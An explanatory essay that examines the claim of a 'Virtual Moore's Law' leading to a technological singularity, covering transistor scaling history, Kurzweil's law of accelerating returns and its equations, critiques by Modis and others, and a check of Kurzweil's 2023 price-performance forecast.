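# The "Virtual Moore's Law": does growth in computing performance lead to a technological singularity?

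## What does the "Virtual Moore's Law" claim?

The "Virtual Moore's Law" is the claim that computer performance will keep doubling at a steady pace, even though chipmakers can no longer get most of the gain by making transistors smaller. Its proponents usually add that this growth is leading to a technological singularity, a point at which machines more intelligent than people take over the advance of technology. The name comes from *Proof that Moore's Law has been replaced by a Virtual Moore's Law*, a blog post by the Lifeboat Foundation, a small American nonprofit whose archive dates the post to 11 December 2016. Its central forecast is that computer performance will "at least double every 18 months for the foreseeable future".

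The forecast rests on five developments. Makers of memory chips had begun to stack storage cells in layers instead of laying them out flat. Nvidia was selling graphics processors with thousands of small processing cores, compared with two to four in a typical Intel processor. Data was moving from slow drives to faster ones and into working memory. Software was starting to improve by learning from experience, which the article calls "computers programming computers". Nvidia was training neural networks to help its engineers design the next chips.

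The author is apparently Eric Klien, founder and president of the Lifeboat Foundation. He calls an earlier piece on the same blog the first of "my" proof articles, and readers who commented on that piece addressed its author as Eric Klien. According to the foundation's *Advisory Board* page, he previously worked in stock-analysis software and web hosting, so he writes as an enthusiast, not a chip engineer. He set up the organisation in 2002 to protect humanity from catastrophic risks, and its fundraising page describes that work as taking place "as we move towards the Singularity". The article is therefore advocacy from a small group that already took the conclusion for granted.

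It is worth examining because it makes in about a thousand words an argument that many others make at length. One day earlier, the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson had published *Updating Moore's Law* (2016), in which he argued that computing power per dollar had compounded since long before Intel existed, and that the lead had passed from Intel to Nvidia. In the same year, Digital Tonto's *3 Reasons to Believe the Singularity Is Near* listed "going beyond Moore's Law" as its first reason. Nvidia, which sells chips, predicted in *The Intelligent Industrial Revolution* that networked devices would get smarter "at a pace way faster than Moore's Law". Most of these arguments draw on the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that exponential growth in technology does not depend on Moore's law alone.

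Klien's first version was more modest. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Proof that The End of Moore's Law is Not The End of The Singularity*, posted on 5 December 2014, opens by conceding that Intel was late with its newest manufacturing process and that a six-year-old computer could still run current programs with few problems, whereas ten years earlier a machine of that age would have been close to useless. Klien wrote that if AI depended on Moore's law for its hardware, it would be unlikely to match human intelligence by 2029, the date Kurzweil had predicted. But he pointed to a Samsung memory drive with cells stacked in layers as a sign that the industry was moving from flat chips to three-dimensional ones. He stressed that anyone could buy the drive, unlike the quantum computers then in laboratories.

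When a reader objected to the word "proof", Lifeboat Foundation's author replied that he meant it to show that factories were mass-producing 3D chips. That use of the word is narrow but defensible. Two years later, the word referred to a much broader claim, that computing as a whole would grow at or above a minimum rate, with no end date.

### What Moore predicted, and where "18 months" comes from

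A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one terminal determines whether current flows between two others. Engineers wire transistors into circuits that store a digit or add two numbers. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a thin piece of silicon that holds the transistors and their wiring. A factory forms the whole pattern on the silicon in a shared series of steps, so the cost of a chip depends much more on its area than on the number of transistors on it. Making transistors smaller therefore used to make each one cheaper.

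In 1965 Gordon Moore was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chipmaker. He drew a line through just five points covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Each point gave the number of components per chip at which the cost of a single component was lowest, so his observation was economic as much as technical. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of packaging across more of them, but with too many components, defects ruin too many chips.

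The number of components on an integrated circuit had doubled every year. In *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, Moore (1965) extended this trend to 1975 and arrived at 65,000 components, which is ten doublings from about 64 (64 × 2¹⁰ = 65,536). He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" and claimed only that he saw no reason for it to change much for at least ten years, in a passage reproduced in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*.

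Ten years later, Moore (1975) examined the sources of this growth in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*. He noted that annual doubling since 1959 implied a roughly 65,000-fold rise in complexity. Part of the rise came from larger chips, but more came from packing components closer together, which was only partly due to finer lines. Line widths fell from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, and a fivefold reduction in width and spacing makes room for about 25 times as many components in a given area. Bigger chips and better layouts account for the large remainder. Proponents of the Virtual Moore's Law can fairly point out that shrinking was never the sole source of the original trend either. Moore also slowed his forecast in 1975, and WikiChip gives the revised doubling interval as 24 months.

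The 18-month figure came from David House, a colleague of Moore's at Intel. He reasoned that chip speed should double sooner than component count because chips were gaining both more components and faster switching. Moore kept to 24 months for components. The Lifeboat Foundation article opens by giving Moore's law as a doubling of transistors per square inch every 18 months, which wrongly applies House's figure for speed to transistor density.

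Over a decade, doubling every 12 months multiplies a quantity by 1,024, doubling every 18 months by about 100, and doubling every 24 months by 32. The Virtual Moore's Law predicts doubling every 18 months. House had derived that rate from a second source of speed, faster switching, but switching had stopped getting faster more than a decade before Klien wrote.

### Why smaller transistors stopped making chips faster

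Faster switching depended on a rule that Robert Dennard and his team at IBM worked out in 1974. A transistor uses energy each time it switches, and the power it draws is roughly proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it takes to raise its voltage by a given amount), V is the voltage, and f is the number of times it switches per second. If every dimension of the transistor and its voltage shrink to 0.7 of their old values, capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value and V² to about 0.49. The smaller transistor also switches faster, so f can rise to about 1.4 times its old value. Together, these changes cut the power per transistor to about half. The transistor's area also halves, so twice as many fit on the chip, and they all run 40% faster without making the chip hotter.

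This pattern, called Dennard scaling, gave buyers a faster computer with each generation of chips for almost thirty years, without any effort from programmers. The processor in IBM's 1981 personal computer ran at about 5 megahertz, or five million clock ticks a second. By 2000, processors ran at about 2 gigahertz, 400 times that rate.

Engineers could not keep lowering the voltage in step with transistor size, because a transistor that switches at a lower voltage also leaks more current when it is supposed to be off. At very small sizes, electrons also tunnel through insulating layers that used to stop them. This leakage heats the chip. Once the voltage stopped falling in step with size, every further rise in clock speed made the chip hotter, and cooling it became too expensive. Clock speeds levelled off at around 3.5 gigahertz in the early 2000s. If they had kept rising at the pace of the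 previous two decades, a processor in 2026 would run at several thousand gigahertz.

Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put two cores on a chip, then four, then more. Extra cores help only with work that a program can divide among them. Hackaday's *Exponential Growth in Linear Time* (2015) says that Moore's law stopped delivering what people had come to expect when this change happened, "sometime around 2005". That is consistent with Klien's own estimate that Intel's processors had improved by about 10% a year since 2006, a rate at which performance takes seven years to double.

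Transistors kept shrinking, but more slowly and at greater expense. In 2018 Mark Papermaster, chief technology officer of the chip designer AMD, said in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *To Keep Pace With Moore's Law, Chipmakers Turn to 'Chiplets'*, "You're still getting more density but it costs more and takes longer." In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks went further and declared the law over after fifty years. The two views differ less than they seem to, because Moore's law describes a specific rate of growth and can end while density keeps increasing much more slowly.

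Progress since then fits both descriptions. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD and others, began volume production of its 3-nanometre process at the end of 2022 and of its 2-nanometre process in the last quarter of 2025. (The names label generations; no part of the transistor measures two nanometres.) According to TSMC, which is unlikely to understate the gain because it is selling the process, the newer process fits at least 15% more circuitry into a given area than the main version of the older one and runs 10 to 15% faster at the same power. Three years at Moore's 1975 rate would have brought nearly three times as many components per chip. Klien's premise that shrinking components on a flat chip could no longer sustain the old growth rate has held up well.

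### Four quantities under one name

Whether his conclusion holds up depends on what "performance" means, and he never fixes it. Denning (2017) complained that people had lumped several kinds of exponential growth together under the heading of Moore's law, though Moore's own rule covered only components on a chip. In the argument over the singularity, four quantities need to be kept apart:

- Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip.
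- The speed of one chip is the number of operations it performs per second.
- Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar buys, after inflation.
- The total computing in use is the combined speed of all the chips that a person, a company or the world has running.

For decades all four rose together, so confusing them did little harm, but they don't have to rise together. The table starts from an imaginary market with a million chips in use, each of which performs a trillion operations per second and costs $100. Each row changes one thing about that market.

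| What happens | Density | Speed of one chip | Price-performance | Total in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker fits the same circuit into half the area, but the new process costs twice as much per square millimetre; owners replace their chips one for one | doubles | same | same | same |
| The maker sells a chip of twice the size and speed at twice the price; owners replace every two old chips with one new one | same | doubles | same | same |
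| The maker has paid off its factory and halves the price; owners buy no more chips than before | same | same | doubles | same |
| Customers buy a second million of the old chip at the old price | same | same | same | doubles |

The first row is an extreme version of Papermaster's complaint. The last row shows growth through spending, which needs no new technology and can continue only as long as the money lasts.

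William Hertling, a reader of the 2014 article, gave a real example in the comments on the Lifeboat Foundation blog. He estimated that growth in processing power had fallen from 53% a year between 2003 and 2008 to 9% a year between 2008 and 2013. He then added up the processing power of all the devices he owned. In 2008 he had a laptop and a modest smartphone; by 2013 he had a newer laptop, a powerful phone and a tablet. His total had grown by 51% a year, almost exactly the earlier rate. Over five years, 9% annual growth adds about half to the starting amount, while 51% annual growth multiplies it nearly eightfold.

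Hertling thought this suggested that the limits on single chips might not matter. His calculations show that total computing power can keep growing after improvements in single chips slow down, but they cover only his own devices and leave out what he paid for them. Adding a phone and a tablet also doesn't speed up a program running on a laptop. Whether many slower processors can replace one fast one depends on the task.

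Of the five developments the 2016 article cites as support, only many-core processors directly raise the number of operations a chip performs per second, and only for programs that suit them. Stacked memory cells hold more data in a given area but perform no calculations. Faster drives cut the time a processor spends waiting. Software that learns may do more with a given machine, which is valuable but isn't growth in hardware. Neural networks that help design chips might in future raise any of the first three quantities distinguished above. Improvements in these five areas don't add up to a doubling time for any one quantity.

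A test of the Virtual Moore's Law has to pick one measure. Price-performance is the fairest choice because Kurzweil's long-run curve uses it and Jurvetson defends it in *Updating Moore's Law* as what customers value, "computation per $ spent". It also excludes growth that comes only from buying more machines.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

The other vague term is the destination. Lifeboat's usage draws on three writers who meant different things.

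In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism behind a technological singularity, though he didn't use the word "singularity". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Its defining feature is a feedback loop in which each machine designs the next.

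Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" in the 1980s and 1990s. He used it for a point beyond which people cannot predict the future, and compared it to the centre of a black hole. In a later summary, reprinted on the website Centauri Dreams, he wrote that people may soon "create (or become) creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". Humans could not foresee what such beings would do, just as a novelist cannot write convincing dialogue for a character far more intelligent than the novelist. In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

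Kurzweil uses the word "singularity" for a stage on a curve. He forecasts that an AI will be able to do everything any human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence "a billion fold by merging with the intelligence we have created" (quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025). Although the change he describes is enormous, he gives it a date and a size, which is hard to reconcile with Vinge's idea that no one can see past the event.

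In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, often because it goes to infinity. For example, 1/(2045 − t) equals 1 in the year 2044, reaches 10 about five weeks before 2045 begins, and has no finite value at 2045 itself. A quantity that doubles every 18 months grows huge but stays finite on every date. Its curve also looks the same from every date, with the last few doublings dwarfing everything before them. Kurzweil's curve, taken by itself, therefore has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

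People have since used "singularity" even more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "we are now in the singularity" but described the transition as one long exponential without a decisive tipping point. His use of the term is closest to Kurzweil's.

The Lifeboat Foundation article merges all three ideas. It says superintelligence will "abruptly trigger runaway technological growth", which is Good's explosion, and that the changes to civilisation will be "unfathomable", which is Vinge's limit. Its evidence that the event is close is a steady growth rate, as in Kurzweil. But a steady growth rate does not imply a sudden break. Such a break would have to come from something that machines do once they are intelligent enough, and no trend in chips can show that they will do it.

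### The argument as a chain

Written out in full, the case from faster computers to the singularity has four steps:

1. The growth of computing is old and general. It began before the chip and has survived several changes of technology, so it does not depend on any one of them.
2. New methods, among them stacked chips, parallel processors and specialised designs, will sustain the growth now that shrinking transistors yields less.
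3. Enough computing will produce human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.
4. Human-level AI will lead to a singularity.

Klien spends nearly all his effort on the second step. He covers the first in one sentence of the 2014 article, which traces computing from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. He asserts the third and fourth without argument, as some of his readers noticed. One commenter on the Lifeboat Foundation blog replied that better AI would require better ideas as well as raw power, and told anyone who hoped to simulate a brain to look first at how complicated a single synapse is.

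An argument of this kind can be improbable even if each step is probable. If someone gives each of the four steps an 80% chance of being true, provided the earlier steps are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Muehlhauser (2012), who takes the prospect of an intelligence explosion seriously, warns against detailed stories about the future for this reason.

The fourth step can also be argued for without the first two. Muehlhauser explicitly does not assume that Moore's law will continue or that hardware sets the pace of software. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work on the dangers of advanced AI starts from Good's idea, says that the singularity he has in mind "has little to do with Moore's Law". Both ask what a sufficiently capable AI could do to improve itself, however it was built. A slowdown in computing would therefore weaken Klien's timetable but leave their argument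 largely unaffected. The last two steps would still need to be argued for even if computing grew very quickly.

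## Why does Kurzweil expect growth to outlast any one technology?

The first step in the chain, that growth in computing doesn't depend on any single technology, comes from Kurzweil. His claim is wider than Moore's law, which he sees as one short episode in a process that started with the first living cells. Critics sometimes treat him as simply extending that law. The economist Quiggin (2026) calls it the key to Kurzweil's case for superhuman AI in *The Singularity has been postponed*, a repost of his 2005 review.

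Kurzweil presents the law of accelerating returns as a rule about evolution, in which he includes technology. Each stage produces methods that the next stage uses, so the stages come faster and faster. On his timeline, the first cells took billions of years to develop, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, and early technologies such as the wheel tens of thousands. By 2001, he thought, a fundamental change of method took only a few years. In a talk that the online magazine Edge published around 2002, he gave computer design as an example. Engineers drew the first computers in pencil, but by the time he spoke, a designer set the main parameters and software worked out twelve levels of detail beneath them.

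In Kurzweil's second feedback loop, people put more resources into improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself should rise. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. At that pace, the twenty-first century would bring about 15,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Kurzweil put the figure at about 20,000 because he expected some further acceleration.

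### Five paradigms and a sixth

Kurzweil calls each basic way of building computers a paradigm, and he counts five by the end of the twentieth century. The first was the electromechanical calculator used in the 1890 American census. Then came relay machines, vacuum-tube computers, machines built from separate transistors, and finally integrated circuits, the only paradigm that Moore's law describes.

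Each paradigm follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as it nears its limits. For instance, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum inside. The computer industry then switched to transistors, which were already used in radios. Kurzweil argues that when people see the end of a paradigm coming, they put more effort into finding the next one. Computing performance can therefore keep growing exponentially even though each paradigm levels off.

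Kurzweil anticipates the objection that exponential growth always exhausts some resource, as rabbits in a new habitat run out of food. He replies that technology draws on the tools it has already produced and on human ingenuity in a changing market, both of which are relatively unbounded. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but he puts that limit a couple of centuries away.

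In 2001 he predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019, when the features on a chip would be a few atoms wide. The sixth paradigm would be what he calls, in Edge's *The Singularity*, "massively parallel computing in three dimensions". He took the idea from the brain, whose connections are millions of times slower than electronic circuits but are packed in three dimensions and all work at once. His favourite candidate was circuitry built from carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, and in the talk of about 2002 he expected computing to move into the third dimension within 10 or 15 years. Klien's main examples in 2016 were stacked memory cells, which are three-dimensional, and many-core processors, which are parallel, though both use ordinary silicon.

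### The model, line by line

Kurzweil turned this account into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. The equations have three variables:

- V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, in calculations per second.
- W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers.
- t is time.

The first line, V = c₁·W, makes computing power V proportional to knowledge W, with c₁ as the constant. Kurzweil calls this conservative, because innovations tend to multiply each other's effects. If a better circuit doubles speed and a better processor layout doubles it again, speed rises by a factor of four, while a model that adds gains would give three.

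The second equation is dW/dt = c₂·V, where dW/dt is how fast knowledge grows and c₂ is the amount of new knowledge that each unit of computing power yields per year. On this assumption, computers produce the knowledge about computers, and the equation has no term for human engineers.

Putting the first line into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂·W. Anything that grows at a rate proportional to its size grows exponentially, so W = W₀·e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start and e is about 2.718. Computing power grows exponentially at the same rate. If c₁c₂ is 0.35 per year, both double about every two years, indefinitely.

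Kurzweil then assumes that the resources people devote to computation, N, also grow exponentially, so N = c₃·e^(c₄t), where c₃ is the starting level and c₄ the growth rate. Knowledge now grows at a rate proportional to both resources and computing power, so dW/dt = c₂·N·V. Its growth rate, previously the constant c₁c₂, becomes c₁c₂·N and rises with N. The solution is W = W₀·exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄t)], where W₀ now only sets the scale. This is called a "double exponential" because the exponent itself grows exponentially.

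The table shows how much difference this makes. Both versions start with a doubling time of two years, but in the second, resources double every ten years.

| Years from start | Doubling time, constant resources | Total growth | Doubling time, rising resources | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 years | 32-fold | 1 year | 148-fold |
| 20 | 2 years | 1,024-fold | 6 months | 3.3 million-fold |
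| 30 | 2 years | 32,768-fold | 3 months | 1.6 quadrillion-fold |

The earlier derivation in the 2001 essay contains a mistake. Kurzweil printed the result as V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t) and called it a double exponential. Raising a power to another power only multiplies the exponents, so V grows as a constant raised to t². Its growth rate rises linearly, far more slowly than he intended. The 2005 version corrects this.

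All these lines are assumptions. Kurzweil doesn't measure any of the four constants, and W has no unit. He introduces data only afterwards, from his collection of historical machines, in which computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He prefers the double exponential to the simple one because these intervals shrink. The curve he draws through the machines comes from a separate formula with its own fitted numbers.

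In the appendix, Kurzweil also derives a double exponential in a different way, by supposing that knowledge has a network effect in which each user of a network with n members gains value in proportion to log n. This adds a term to the growth equation, giving dW/dt = W + W·ln W, which does not depend on spending. He considers steeper equations that reach infinity at a finite date, but rejects them because matter and energy appear finite. Because two unrelated mechanisms produce the same kind of curve, a good fit to the data can't show that either mechanism is real.

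### An explanation without a law of evolution

In 2017, the computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis explained the growth of computing through the ordinary workings of the industry. They looked for conditions that permit exponential growth at three levels.

A chip's performance is a count of simple steps, and the chip consists of huge numbers of nearly identical parts, so shrinking the parts directly raises the count. Car fuel economy can't be improved this way. Nobody knows how to build a car that gets about 1,600 miles per gallon, which is what six doublings of the best fuel economy of the time would have produced.

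A faster chip does little to speed up the whole computer if it has to wait for memory or data links, or if the machine can't get rid of the heat. Engineers have to remove these bottlenecks in every generation of computers, and for a long time they did. Denning and Lewis cite figures for machines built between 1946 and 2009, in which both speed and computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years.

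The third level is adoption. People who use a new technology show it to others, so the number of users n grows as dn/dt = a·n, where a is the rate at which each user recruits new ones. Growth is exponential until few people are left to persuade, and then it slows, which makes the curve S-shaped. Sales to the growing market fund the next round of chips. This money is needed because the cost of a chip factory doubles roughly every four years.

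Like Kurzweil, Denning and Lewis argue that companies jump to another technology when the current one nears the flat part of its curve, and they too expected exponential growth to continue for decades. But they make no claims about cells or brains, and their explanation doesn't require a double exponential. They also state that growth will slow if nobody has a better technology ready, if engineers can't clear some bottleneck, or if customers stop buying. They expect a next technology because earlier jumps succeeded and many engineers are optimistic about the alternatives now in research, not because their equations predict one.

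### Did each paradigm bring about the next?

Kurzweil's theory requires that the approaching limit of one technology lead to the development of the next, not just that one replace the other. The dates fit this poorly. He places the first programmable computers in the Second World War and the transistor around 1947. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, developed the transistor as a better amplifier and switch when electronic computers were a few years old and far from their limits. Integrated circuits followed around 1958, when transistors had only begun to replace tubes in computers.

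Pressure can explain why the industry adopted a replacement that was already available, but not why one was available. Availability matters more for the sixth paradigm, because the industry has had plenty of warning that transistors would stop shrinking, and warning alone doesn't make a substitute physically possible.

The number of paradigms also depends partly on how one counts them. An integrated circuit is made of transistors, so one could treat the fourth and fifth paradigms as one. One could also count the change to CMOS, the low-power circuit design used in nearly all modern chips, as a new paradigm, though Kurzweil lists it as an ordinary innovation. In a recent talk, transcribed on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, he starts in 1939 and names four technologies. He adds that nobody looking at his chart can see where one type of hardware ends and another begins. This is evidence for a steady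 trend but not for the S-curves. If each paradigm flattened before the next took over, one would expect to see some trace of it in the chart, and in 2001 he had pointed out such traces in charts of other technologies.

*Review of Kurzweil The Singularity is Near*, on the forum LessWrong, includes the complaint that he picked technologies that fit his law and passed over the many that don't, along with the fair reply that this complaint is much less useful without specifics. Fuel economy is one counterexample. Clock speed is another, from within computing, since no new paradigm has revived its growth since it levelled off. A rule that holds only in some fields can still be useful, but only if one can tell in advance which fields those are. Denning and Lewis at least offer a criterion, which is that the product is made of many identical parts that still work when engineers shrink them.

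The evidence for acceleration across the whole of evolution is weaker still. Kurzweil's charts of it use lists of milestones, from the big bang to the internet, compiled by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. Modis explained in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that two of his fourteen lists were not independent of the rest, because he had supplied the dates for one and the other consisted of his own guesses. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, the average of thirteen of the others, and presented all fifteen as independent sources. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes Kurzweil as offering the law as proof that the singularity is inevitable. Four replacements in one unusually successful industry and a set of milestones that their own compiler distrusts are too little evidence for that claim.

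### Could the whole series be one S-curve?

Besides questioning the data, Modis argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long, and that what looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) writes the curve as X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when growth reaches half the ceiling, and α is the steepness. Long before t₀, the formula is almost identical to an exponential. When growth has reached 13% of the ceiling, the matching exponential is still only 15% higher than the S-curve, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. A trend can therefore look exponential when only a sevenfold increase remains.

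One critic responds to Kurzweil's succession of paradigms by arguing that a series of small S-curves often adds up to a large one. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Each wave looked like a fresh start, but both series ended. Kurzweil doesn't dispute that the large curve exists, but he disagrees about the height of its ceiling, which he thinks is centuries away.

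Modis tries to estimate the ceiling on computing growth with a rule of thumb: a process that has completed less than about 10% of its growth can't yet have had a serious impact on society. Computing clearly has had one, so its ceiling should be no more than about ten times the present level, or fourteen times on his most generous example. The estimate is weak because it depends on choosing when the impact became serious. Modis criticises Kurzweil for speaking of the "knee" of an exponential curve, because the knee's position depends on the graph's vertical scale. But he then picks knees by eye for American oil production and world population, and derives his ceilings from them.

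In 2012 Modis predicted that Moore's law had at most three doublings left, which would leave transistor counts less than eight times higher. Nvidia's largest chip that year had about 7 billion transistors. Its GeForce 5090 of 2025 has 92.2 billion, according to Harper, in *Change that's too fast for humans*. That thirteenfold rise exceeds Modis's limit, although growth did slow, as he expected, to one doubling every three and a half years. He also underestimated the spread of the internet, expecting use outside America and Europe to level off at 33% of the population. Worldwide, about two-thirds of people were online by 2024.

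Both errors arise because data from the early part of an S-curve hardly constrain its ceiling. Modis himself reports an uncertainty of up to 75% either way for one long-run population curve. So his argument doesn't establish that computing is close to its limit, only that decades of exponential growth are no evidence against a nearby one. Kurzweil's case relies heavily on that growth.

Modis also suspects that the double exponential is an artefact, because it appears only when Kurzweil divides performance by price. If performance rises along one S-curve and price falls along another, the ratio can outpace either curve for a while, but it can also grow more slowly than a simple exponential. Modis therefore considers it guesswork to extend the ratio without estimating the two curves separately.

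### How many researchers does a doubling take?

Kurzweil's second model makes one claim that can be checked: the growth rate of computing power is proportional to the resources devoted to it, so doubling the resources should double the rate. This follows because V is proportional to W, which lets knowledge be eliminated from the equations.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured something close to this. They added up the research spending of the main semiconductor firms and equipment makers and divided it by the wage of a highly skilled worker to get an effective number of researchers. In the working-paper version, they estimated that this number rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept doubling about every two years. If each researcher had stayed as productive as in 1971, growth would have been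 18 times faster by 2014, and counts would have doubled every 40 days.

The factor depends on whose research is counted. The narrowest count across the industry gives 8. Counting only Intel and AMD gives 352, which overstates the trend because both firms were tiny in 1971. Every count shows an increase. Over the roughly 21 doublings in the period, a factor of 18 means that each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before.

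Kurzweil's second equation already includes rising resources, but there they make growth accelerate, whereas in the semiconductor industry they only kept it steady. To match the finding, the equation needs another term for the increasing difficulty of each step. Over those four decades, that term cancelled the whole effect of the extra resources, which removes the double exponential. Better computers also make better design tools, but this doesn't restore the double exponential, because chip designers had those tools throughout the period and output per researcher still fell.

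The comparison is inexact because Bloom and colleagues measured transistor counts and research spending, while Kurzweil's V is computing power per dollar and his N covers all spending on computation. But Kurzweil's own figures also conflict with his equation. The growth rate he reports tripled between the first half of the twentieth century and 2001, so the equation implies that resources roughly tripled too. In 2005 he put them at about a trillion dollars a year. A third of that is hundreds of billions a year, which is implausibly high for the era of punched-card tabulators.

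Even on this defence, then, growth in computing has depended on a research effort that grew by nearly 7% a year, rather than feeding on itself as the first model describes. The supply of skilled people can't grow at that rate forever. Growth would sustain itself as Kurzweil describes only if machines did the research themselves, and his equations assume this by leaving out the engineers.

### What Kurzweil holds now

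Kurzweil has kept to his predicted dates of 2029 and 2045, according to a Hungarian news report, ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026). The report also summarises his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in which he predicts that nanorobots will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to computers, and that human intelligence will grow as much as a millionfold. He is now more cautious about the date than many in the industry he inspired. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Elon Musk and the founders of the payments company Stripe as saying that the singularity has already begun.

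Kurzweil still treats Moore's law as part of something larger, calling it "a piece of it" in a podcast interview (TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 transcript*). He says that the computing a given sum buys has increased 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939, and that better software can bring further gains of millions to one, depending on the task. He now credits this growth with making large language models possible.

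A 75 quadrillion-fold increase over more than eighty years is about 56 doublings, or an average of one every year and a half, the same rate as in Klien's forecast. In the recent talk Kurzweil calls the trend a smooth exponential, but in 2001 he emphasized that it was bending upwards, with the doubling time already down to a year.

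## Has price-performance followed the predicted curve?

Kurzweil's 2001 essay predicted that price-performance would grow faster than exponentially, while his recent talks show steady exponential growth. The two curves give very different forecasts within a few decades. More than twenty years of price data have accumulated since the essay, which is enough to check its steeper curve.

Kurzweil's evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each machine, he calculated how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, in constant dollars. The chart's vertical axis is logarithmic, so a steady doubling time would give a straight line. To his surprise, the points curved upwards. He got his doubling times of three years, then two, then one from this curve.

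The curve he fitted to the points is

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((Year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

where S is the number of calculations per second (cps) that $1,000 buys. In 1900 the inner power equals 1, so the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, and $1,000 bought a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second, or one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 the exponent is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, which gives 2.5 billion calculations per second. The bend comes from the ratio 20.40/6.00, which is 3.4: the first term of the exponent grows 3.4-fold every century. The doubling time implied by the formula falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2023.

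*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* uses the formula to make three dated forecasts. Around 2023, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ cps, Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain. Around 2037, one cent would buy the same amount. Around 2049, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ cps, his figure for ten billion brains. Between the first two dates, price-performance would have to improve 100,000-fold in fourteen years, doubling every ten months.

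### What $1,000 bought in 2023

Kurzweil has since given a figure in a TED talk that can be compared with his first forecast. According to notes headed *in the past 85 years, computing power has increased by 75 quadrillion*, he said that a 1939 machine performed 0.0000007 calculations per second (cps) per dollar and that a Google computer can now do 130 billion. The second number makes sense only if it is also per dollar. That is 1.3 × 10¹⁴ cps per $1,000, about 77 times less than the 10¹⁶ he had forecast for 2023. The formula reaches 1.3 × 10¹⁴ at about the start of 2017.

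His numbers are not quite consistent. Growth from 0.0000007 to 130 billion calculations per second per dollar is a factor of about 186 quadrillion, not the 75 quadrillion he gives. The forecast failed on either figure, but if the ratio and the starting figure are right, the modern machine performs only about 52 billion calculations per second per dollar, nearly 200 times fewer than predicted.

Inflation accounts for a small part of the gap. The 2005 appendix doesn't state which year's dollars it uses. If it uses 2005 dollars, $1,000 in the forecast is worth a little over $1,500 in 2023, and the shortfall drops from 77-fold to about 50-fold. On a curve this steep, that difference equals only about half a year of growth.

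The number format has a larger effect on measured price-performance. A rate of 130 billion operations per second per dollar would fit Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip with a peak of 393 trillion 8-bit operations per second, at a price near $3,000. (Google did not sell the chip, so any price is an estimate.) Most personal computers at the turn of the century, however, worked with 32-bit numbers. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in late 2022 for about $1,600, performs about 83 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and about 660 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Those rates equal about 5 × 10¹³ and 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per $1,000, so comparing the card's 32-bit figure with other chips' 8-bit figures would understate its price-performance about eightfold.

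Kurzweil's 2001 forecast had a condition that the 2005 appendix leaves out. His figures for 2000 onwards assumed the simple calculations that neural networks use, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor, a gain he equated to about six years of progress. One could use this condition to defend the predicted date, because without the factor of 100, the forecast for ordinary calculations in 2023 would be about 10¹⁴ per $1,000, and the RTX 4090 reaches half of that with 32-bit numbers.

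But accepting that reading means abandoning the claim people remember, that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ cps of the kind a brain-like program needs. Google's chip does exactly the cheap calculations Kurzweil had in mind, and it is the one that falls short by a factor of 77. His formula also runs smoothly through 2000, with no jump where a switch to calculations a hundred times cheaper could have occurred.

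### Did growth speed up during the twentieth century?

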